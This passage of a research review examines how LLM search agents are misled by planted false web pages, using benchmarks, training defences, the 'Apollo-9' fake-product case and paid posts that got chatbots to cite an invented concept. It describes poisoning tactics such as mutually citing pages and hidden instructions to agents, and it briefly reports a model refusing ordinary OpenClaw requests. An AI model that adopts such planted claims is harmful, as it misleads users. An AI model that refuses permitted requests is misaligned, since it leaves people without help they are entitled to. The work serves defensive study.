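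Further searching did not make the agents reliably better at recognising bad evidence. The judge model also scored whether an answer identified what was wrong with the false pages, such as several of them sharing one origin. This score changed only slightly with further searching, and the confidence intervals for the change often included zero. An agent can make a better recommendation simply because it found a real brand it preferred, but that may not help on a question where the false page offers the only easy answer.

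The cautionary prompt raised the verification yield from about 2 per cent to about 17 per cent at every level of apparent support, yet agents still recommended the invented brands more often as that support grew. Bi and colleagues suggest that checking overturns a false belief less often when the belief seems well supported. However, the whole increase in recommendations could have come from the roughly 83 per cent of runs that produced no independent evidence.

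The verification yield also does not count cases where an agent looks for independent evidence about an invented brand, finds none and correctly drops the brand, because the definition requires a page with substantial new evidence. The 17 per cent is therefore a low estimate of how often agents checked.

With the cautionary prompt, 9 of 11 eligible runs recovered at level 1, 6 of 9 at level 2, and 2 of 3 at level 3. The 95 per cent interval at level 3 spans about 21 to 94 per cent, so the data can't show whether recovery becomes harder at higher levels. Overall, 17 of these 23 runs recovered, although Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely turns into recovery. Agents rarely favoured a brand and then obtained independent evidence about it. GPT-5.6-sol could not contribute any cases because its logs contain no text between the searches and the answer that could show whether it had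 favoured the brand earlier.

Forcing an agent to search more does little when many pages repeat the same falsehood. Yang and colleagues made Search-R1 continue for at least three turns, with eight copies of the false claim in the corpus. Its conditional deference fell from 69.1 to 55.5 per cent, so it still gave the planted answer on more than half the questions it could otherwise answer. Another trained agent, AWA-RL, did no better with twice the search budget, as its deference was 61.8 per cent, compared with 58.6 on the original budget. An extra search helps only if the query is different, and an agent that has already accepted the false claim may just search for it again.

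Checking a report after it is finished has a similar weakness. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested two remedies on DeerFlow with three language models: a prompt to treat retrieved information as unverified until other sources confirmed it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without either, 60 to 76 per cent of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The prompt lowered this to 37 to 57 per cent, and the checking agent to 20 to 58 per cent.

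Using both remedies gave the best result for two models, and the lowest share of reports with the false conclusion was 15 per cent. For Intern-S1-Pro, though, using both left 62 per cent of reports with the false conclusion, slightly more than using either remedy alone. The checking agent searched the same mixture of true and false documents as the original agent, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

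### Reasoning and the price of caution

Many models can reason in writing before they act. Bi and colleagues switched this reasoning on and off in two models while keeping the questions, prompts and tools the same. The table shows how often the models were fooled across all three levels.

| Setting | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no reasoning | 47.8% | 50.3% |
| Cautionary prompt only | 30.1% | 43.3% |
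| Reasoning only | 38.1% | 34.2% |
| Both | 21.3% | 23.5% |

Reasoning lowered the fooled rate by 8.8 to 19.8 points, depending on the model and prompt. The prompt helped Kimi-K3 more, while reasoning helped Qwen3.8-27B more. Combining the two cut the rate by about 27 points for each model, the largest improvement in the benchmark, but more than one run in five still ended with a bad recommendation. Reasoning is also not enough when finding the truth takes several steps. In the MiroFlow test, the false page still lowered GPT-5.4's score by 48 points at high reasoning effort.

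The verification prompt added an average of 1.82 searches or page visits per question and raised token use by 24.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 used 52 per cent more tokens, but its fooled rate fell by 12 to 19 points. GPT-5.6-sol made about three extra calls per question and used 28 per cent more tokens, but its fooled rate barely changed.

The prompt also seemed to make answers less useful. A judge model that didn't know which brands were invented scored usefulness from 0 to 2. On the noisy corpora, all ten agents scored 0.01 to 0.27 points lower with the cautionary prompt. On the clean corpus, the average score was 1.42 with either prompt.

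With the standard prompt, answers scored higher for usefulness on the noisy corpora (1.75 on average) than on the clean one (1.42). A judge that can't identify the invented brands will probably give credit for recommending them, since the false pages supply plenty of attractive detail. Some of the usefulness score lost under the cautionary prompt may therefore have come from bad advice. The clean-corpus scores are the better guide to the prompt's side effects, and they suggest that it did little harm on ordinary questions.

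### Training agents to look past repeated claims

Search agents already have habits from training when they receive a prompt, and some of those habits make them more likely to accept false content. Developers often train search agents by rewarding correct answers on a clean corpus. This teaches an agent that it can safely stop at the first passage that states an answer, and that guessing carries no penalty. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its conditional deference with eight false copies rose from 58.8 to 67.7 per cent.

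Their alternative training has two stages. In the first, the model imitates successful searches that go past the false copies. To answer a two-step question, these searches look up the connecting person or place instead of the answer that the copies suggest. In the second stage, the model practises on clean and altered corpora and receives a reward after each attempt:

- 1 for a correct answer if it has retrieved the passage that proves it
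- 0.25 for a correct answer without that passage
- 0 for declining to answer a question that has an answer
- −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is 0.1

Declining earns 1 when the experimenters have removed the evidence. There is also a small bonus for retrieving useful passages, whatever the answer.

These rewards determine when answering is worthwhile. Suppose that the agent has the proving passage and that its answer has a probability *p* of being right. Answering then has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*)λ, while declining has a reward of 0. Answering is better if

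*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ at 0.1, answering is better than declining when the chance of being right is above 9 per cent. A correct answer without the passage that proves it scores only 0.25, which raises the threshold to 0.1 / 0.35, or about 29 per cent. Ordinary training sets λ to zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining.

The table compares the untrained Qwen2.5-7B with versions given each of the two kinds of training. The deference and accuracy figures come from tests with eight false copies, except in the last row, which shows average accuracy on seven standard question sets without planted pages.

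| Measure | Untrained | Ordinary training | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional deference | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Correct answers | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Declined when the evidence was missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |
| Correct on standard questions | 28.8% | 36.5% | 34.9% |

The new training halved deference but lowered scores on standard questions by 1.6 points compared with ordinary training. Part of that drop came from the agent declining to answer too often. It declined 27.8 per cent of the time even when the evidence was in the corpus, only about 10 points less than when the evidence was missing.

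Reporting only the percentage-point drop from clean to noisy accuracy would have hidden most of the improvement. Averaged over the two test sets, accuracy fell by 12.2 points for the untrained model (from 17.7 to 5.5 per cent) and by 10.6 points for the newly trained model (from about 27 to 16.7 per cent). These drops are similar because training also raised clean accuracy, but the untrained model lost 69 per cent of its correct answers, while the trained model lost 39 per cent.

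Some of the gain depends on the false claims being worded like those used in training. In one test set, the same model wrote the false claims as in training, and deference was 19.0 per cent. In the other, a different model wrote them, and deference was 38.8 per cent, still well below the untrained model's 60.5 per cent on the same questions. Yang and colleagues applied the new training only to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the gain for a much larger agent is unclear.

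They also compared other remedies. A general defensive prompt did not help the untrained model, whose deference was 61.0 per cent with the prompt. TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of similar passages, cut deference to 22.8 per cent but raised accuracy only to 9.4 per cent. When the eight copies were true, the filter lowered accuracy from about 47 to 23 per cent, because it removed similar passages whether they were right or wrong. Another method, in which several copies of a model debate the documents, declined to answer 76 per cent of the questions on the clean corpus.

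Training on fixed documents has produced smaller gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use the good parts of a mixed set of passages and reject the rest. Its success rate on 325 questions rose from 22.5 to 26.5 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its performance on clean HotpotQA questions and a general knowledge test did not noticeably decline. Most of the test items also contained hidden instructions, so they only partly concern misleading documents.

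Training on false evidence can teach an agent to distrust web pages, and it may then fabricate evidence unless it has something better to rely on. *SOAR* (2026) replaced correct evidence with misleading evidence in 5 per cent of the training examples. Search-R1 learned to distrust its sources, and the rate at which it fabricated evidence rose from 16.1 to 18.2 per cent. The rate for the study's new method rose by only 0.3 points, and its accuracy fell half as much as that of the comparison agents.

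### Reporting a disagreement instead of resolving it

An agent that can't tell which source is right could say that they disagree. In the supplier task, telling the user that a trade review and a delivery record conflict would give them a reason to check one delivery, which they wouldn't have if the answer were only "Orison Fabrication".

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether a text acknowledges such conflicts. Their method splits the text into single claims and compares each claim with every source separately. A language model labels the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. One score is the share of claims that have at least one source on each side. The other averages, over all claims,

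contradicting sources / (supporting sources + contradicting sources)

Lower is better for both measures. If the agent writes that Orison delivered everything on time, and one page supports this while one record contradicts it, the claim counts as conflicted and its ratio is 0.5. If the agent instead writes that a review praised Orison's punctuality but that a record shows a late delivery, both sources support the sentence and the ratio is 0.

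With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the labelling correctly detected whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93.5 per cent of 2,293 test cases. However, the scores treat all sources as equally reliable. A true statement about Brindle Components would count as conflicted because the false review contradicts it, and so would a false statement about Orison. The scores therefore measure openness about disagreement, and an experimenter still needs an answer key to measure accuracy.

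Prompts had little effect on the share of conflicted claims in reports. Liu and colleagues gave three models sets of conflicting pages and asked for 100 short reports from each. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share was 51.3 per cent with a plain prompt, 50.4 with a request to be balanced, and 50.2 with detailed rules for handling disagreement. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent. The scoring method may partly explain these results, because it can count two conflicted claims when a report attributes X to one source and Y to another in separate sentences, even if the report as a whole is balanced.

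Telling a model about a specific conflict worked better. Liu and colleagues had four models answer questions about common misconceptions using Google results, then showed each model the conflicts the method had found and let it answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points, although a prompt that only asked the model to pay attention to the evidence produced some of that gain. Among questions with a detected conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. One of the four models first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because more of the pages said that chewing was illegal.

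This approach requires many comparisons for long reports, because it checks every claim against every source. A report with 40 claims and 30 sources would need 1,200 comparisons. The approach also can't help when there is no disagreement between sources. The pages about an invented brand all agree, and an agent that stops after reading one false page has nothing to compare it with.

Other conflict detectors still leave open who should decide which source is right. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) reports that estimating conflict cut false statements from 72.1 to 38.5 per cent in tests where the retrieved text contradicts what the model learned in training. A system that learns to favour retrieved text in such conflicts could do worse when the text is false. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) instead detects disagreement between passages and leaves a person to resolve it.

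The usual scoring gives no credit for that choice. In *DRNOISE*, an agent that reported the conflict without committing to a supplier would count as wrong, just like one that named Orison. Testing this remedy requires counting three outcomes (correct, wrong and flagged as disputed) on both corpora. The clean corpus matters because an agent could avoid every false answer by calling everything disputed.

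## Whether results from sealed corpora hold on the open web

On the open web, a false page misleads a user only if the search engine returns it and the agent accepts it. Most experiments on frozen corpora measure acceptance, because they are designed so that the agent almost certainly sees the false page. On the web, whether the agent sees it depends on several factors that a frozen corpus leaves out.

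### What a frozen corpus leaves out

BM25 and embedding retrievers rank a page by its text. Commercial search engines also consider who published it, and they demote pages designed to manipulate the rankings. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that by June 2026 Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate its AI answers. Southern also cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such rules are hard to enforce.

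Who publishes a page can strongly affect whether an AI search platform cites it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. On Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, the 20 most-cited websites supplied 70.8 per cent of the citations, compared with 20.5 per cent on DeepSeek. Baidu's own sites made up 24.4 per cent of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other platforms.

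The team then wrote five pairs of articles about obscure places, matching the structure and length within each pair. One article went on a site the platforms often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared first. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles before any platform cited one, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations within a week. An ordinary retriever searching a frozen corpus would rank the same text about equally well on any of these sites.

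Live pages also change, and search services can be slow to reflect the changes. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, kept citing the deleted pages for the remaining four days of the test.

A corpus with planted pages also cannot show how common false claims are on the open web, because the experimenter decides how many tasks get a planted page, and that share largely determines the average loss.

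These omissions don't all bias the results in the same direction. Real ranking systems probably filter out many false pages that a plain retriever would return, so tests on frozen corpora may overstate how often agents encounter them. But people who want to mislead an agent can adapt to the ranking system by posting on sites that already appear in its results. Of the 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tried, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

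### Filtering live search results

Experimenters can't delete misleading pages from the live web, but if they supply the agent's search tool, they can change what it returns. For example, if the agent normally sees ten results, software between the agent and the search engine can request 30. In the noisy condition, the software returns the top ten unchanged. In the clean condition, it removes the misleading pages from the 30 and returns the top ten that remain. It must also stop the agent from opening a removed page through a link.

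This works like a replacement design in which the search engine supplies the neutral documents. They are on topic and rank only slightly lower than the pages they replace, which solves much of the matching problem. However, a page that moves up may contain the true answer, and the clean condition then gains evidence as well as losing a falsehood. The experimenter would need to check the new pages for the true answer and report how often it appeared.

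Labelling is the hardest part of running this comparison on the open web, because someone has to judge each page before the agent sees it, and agents write different queries on every run. One solution is to save the search results from a first round of runs, have people label them, and replay them in both the clean and noisy conditions. Queries with no saved match would go to the live search engine, so the agent would still see a few unlabelled false pages. The method also can't test commercial chatbots that search on their own company's servers.

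A study of this kind would have to be large. If misleading pages bear on 5 per cent of ordinary tasks and the agent adopts the false claim in half of those, the loss is 2.5 percentage points. If 10 per cent of tasks also change outcome between conditions, the study would need about 1,250 tasks by Kotawala's formula. Running the comparison only on tasks whose search results contain a misleading page, and estimating separately how often that occurs, would be cheaper.

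No experiment described so far has removed naturally occurring false pages from live search results and filled the gaps with other results. The closest experiment instead inserts false pages into real results.

### False pages among real Google results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built this test, SearchGEO, in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* It has 44 questions asking for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agent's first search returns saved Google results, with the top one or top three replaced by false pages that promote a particular product or service. Later searches on other subjects go to live Google. Each question also runs once with nothing replaced, as a clean baseline, though these real results may also contain falsehoods.

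The team tested 13 models, each on 264 manipulated cases and 44 clean ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted product. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini did so twice, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 83 times, or in 31.4 per cent of cases. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of manipulation:

| Manipulation | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
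| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that looks institutional | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The overall rates therefore understate the danger from misleading documents, because they include prompt injection and two other tricks that rarely work. The last three rows are the closest to misleading documents, and their rates average 25.4 per cent for all models and 55.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

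For Gemini 3 Flash, the number of apparently independent false sources mattered more than their rank. One false page misled the model in 39 per cent of cases, two in 55 per cent and three in 77 per cent, while repeating a single source made little difference. Moving three false pages from the top of the list to the middle or bottom had no significant effect, which is further evidence that agents don't simply trust the first result.

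The two most resistant models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on knowledge from its training. If so, that would help explain why the larger GPT-5.4 did so badly in *DRNOISE*, where the companies are invented and training provides no knowledge of them.

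A smaller test with unfamiliar products supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues asked models for add-on skills for agent software such as OpenClaw and planted three pages recommending a skill that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in 17 of 18 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But Claude also failed to give a useful answer in all ten OpenClaw scenarios that had no planted pages, so some of its resistance came from refusing this kind of request.

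A model's scores may not hold for a product built on it, either. With OpenClaw's default set-up, the institutional-looking page succeeded 31.8 points more often against Gemini 3 Flash but 11.4 points less often against DeepSeek V4 Flash.

SearchGEO assumes that the false pages have already reached the top results. The evidence on whether an ordinary person or company can get them there comes from the live web.

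### An invented fitness band and an invented concept

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed chatbots recommending the "Apollo-9", a fitness band that didn't exist. Its investigation had used a commercial tool called Liqing to publish fake expert reviews, rankings and user feedback about the band. One chatbot repeated planted claims about "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Probe* reports that two chatbots the broadcast did not name ranked the band among their top choices. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026).

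Since the product was fictitious, the recommendations must have come from the planted pages. The broadcast therefore shows that publishing misleading pages can lead chatbots to recommend a product. The success rate can't be calculated from the press accounts, which omit how many questions the investigators asked and how often the chatbots ignored the band.

Liu and colleagues provide better figures. In April 2026 they published 27 articles, covering the same three topics on each of nine publishing sites. The topics were an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a subject that people already discussed. Each article contained markers (distinctive phrases or numbers) that the team could recognise in an answer. They then queried the ten AI search platforms daily for a week.

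| Topic | Platforms that cited an article | Later answers citing one | Later answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The last two columns count only answers from the day a platform first cited an article onward, and leave out platforms that never cited one. Over the whole week, 17.5 per cent of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5 per cent contained a marker.

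ChatGPT, Grok, Perplexity and Google's AI search were among the platforms that cited the made-up concept. Southern (2026) writes in a summary, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, that other topics "mostly didn't land". That is a fair description of the opinion and the product, but not of the ten other invented topics the team tried, with three posts each. Nine of those ten got at least one citation or marker, and five or more platforms cited the posts on seven of them. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4 per cent cited a planted post.

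Getting an LLM to cite false web content can cost very little. For $14, a marketing firm published 13 posts about a fictitious research method in less than half an hour, and Doubao cited one of them within the next hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

A citation or a marker doesn't mean the platform endorsed the claim, though. The questions were also about the invented thing itself, so no true pages competed with the planted ones. The opinion topic did have that competition, and its markers appeared in only three of 85 later answers. This fits the finding from frozen corpora that false claims do less harm when other pages address the question directly. But the topics differed in other ways too, and Liu and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any single cause.

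An earlier test shows how hard it is to study real conflicts with invented subjects. In December 2025 the marketing-software company Ahrefs made up a luxury paperweight company, spread conflicting stories about it, and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. Almost all of the platforms repeated planted stories that the fake company's official FAQ denied, according to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*. A critic at Search Engine Journal objected that the models were not choosing between truth and lies. This is a good objection, because the official denial was also invented and the platforms had no independent fact to find.

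### How deployed chatbots handled state propaganda

Chatbots did much better with false claims about real events. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR, the American broadcaster, ran in mid-July with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and for each wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. For example, they asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a monastery that Russia had shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

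The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of cases. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, got no credit for mentioning the lack of official confirmation in the sixth paragraph of an answer that attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a magazine that had never published it.

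The AI summaries above search results did worse, although together they debunked more than half the stories. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories they addressed, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

NPR also found that complete failures were less common for chatbots than for ordinary search results, but more common for the summaries. The comparison is rough because a chatbot failed completely if it met none of the three conditions for a debunk, while a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood.

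A three-quarters success rate is far better than the noisy-corpus scores in *DRNOISE* or *Synthetic Web*, most likely because good evidence was easy to find. These were prominent news stories, and reliable outlets had probably covered many of them. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The chatbots may also have avoided many of the false pages. NPR's results can't rule this out, because it did not test what the chatbots did after reading a false page. NPR did find that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story, which suggests that such pages do some harm when chatbots read them.

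The test is also small, with 180 chatbot answers about only 15 stories. If all six chatbots tended to succeed or fail on the same stories, the margin of error could be as wide as 22 points either way. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the failed answers gave useful context. The companies have since changed some of the results, and Microsoft no longer shows summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with it, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions.

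### Why a low score on the noisy web is not enough

*MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the open web with 162 questions that require evidence from images, video or audio as well as text. The questions were designed to bring up incomplete, conflicting or misleading search results. Average accuracy was 22.3 per cent, but this does not by itself show that misleading pages do enormous damage.

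That average covers 25 combinations of model and search setting. In nine of them the model couldn't search, so web pages can't have caused its errors. The 16 combinations with search averaged 26.5 per cent.

Most of the remaining errors probably have other causes too. The best agent, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 40.1 per cent when it searched and 47.7 per cent when Wang and colleagues gave it the correct evidence, so it failed more than half of the questions even without misleading pages. Misleading pages probably lowered its search score by at most the 7.6-point difference, which also includes every failure to find the right source. Such failures were likely, since 87.7 per cent of the evidence the agent retrieved was text, compared with 31.4 per cent of the evidence in the dataset.

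Wang and colleagues write that conflicting or partly relevant pages often distract the stronger agents. This may be true, but measuring the effect would require running the same questions again with the misleading pages filtered out. Without that second run, the results don't separate errors caused by false pages from other errors, such as misreading a diagram.

### BrowseComp-Plus in a corpus of 553 million documents

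A much larger frozen corpus can restore some of the web's variety while keeping the experiment controlled. In August 2026, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues moved 57 of the BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix in *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*. Nobody chose ClimbMix's distracting documents to suit the questions, so any false or outdated pages are there for the same reasons as on the web. The strongest agent lost only five points of accuracy, but it made 63 per cent more search calls, and its recall of evidence documents fell from 84.3 to 21.4 per cent.

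The fall in recall looks worse than it is, because ClimbMix repeats the same facts many times. The October version of the benchmark has about 143 relevant documents per question, compared with about six in BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 12.1 per cent of the relevant documents, but these supported 75.5 per cent of the reasoning steps.

Finding and using evidence in a corpus this large is still difficult. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the relevant documents directly, it correctly answered 32 of the 34 questions it had missed across their four question sets. The test doesn't show whether the agent had failed to find the evidence or had found it and reasoned badly.

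The larger corpus doesn't yet measure the harm from misleading pages, because its labels mark supporting documents but not false ones. The choice of questions may also hide some of that harm. The team kept a question only if the corpus supported every part of it. They dropped questions when documents disagreed in a way the auditors couldn't resolve, and false pages may matter most on those questions. NVIDIA also filtered the collection for training language models, which probably removed some of the worst pages.

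Even so, ClimbMix would suit a replacement design that uses naturally occurring falsehoods. Researchers could label the misleading pages that agents retrieve, replace them with neutral ones, and rerun the same questions. They would still be using a plain retriever instead of a commercial ranking system, but they would not have to write the false pages themselves.

### The newest models

None of these studies reports results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is still unknown how well the strongest current models resist misleading pages. GPT-6.1 Sol is the newest model in the live-web and large-corpus tests, but it was not tested against planted false pages there.

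Results for older models are a poor guide to newer ones, even within one company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a promoted product in SearchGEO, but in the shopping tests of Bi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended an invented brand in 30 to 52 per cent of runs with the standard prompt. The tests differ in language, in the false pages and in how much praise counts as a recommendation, so the gap may come from the tests as much as from the models. A newer version can also do worse on some kinds of false pages. In SearchGEO, false pages misled Gemini 3.5 Flash less often overall than Gemini 3 Flash (25.8 per cent of cases compared with 31.4), but pages that cited one another misled it more often (75.0 per cent compared with 65.9).
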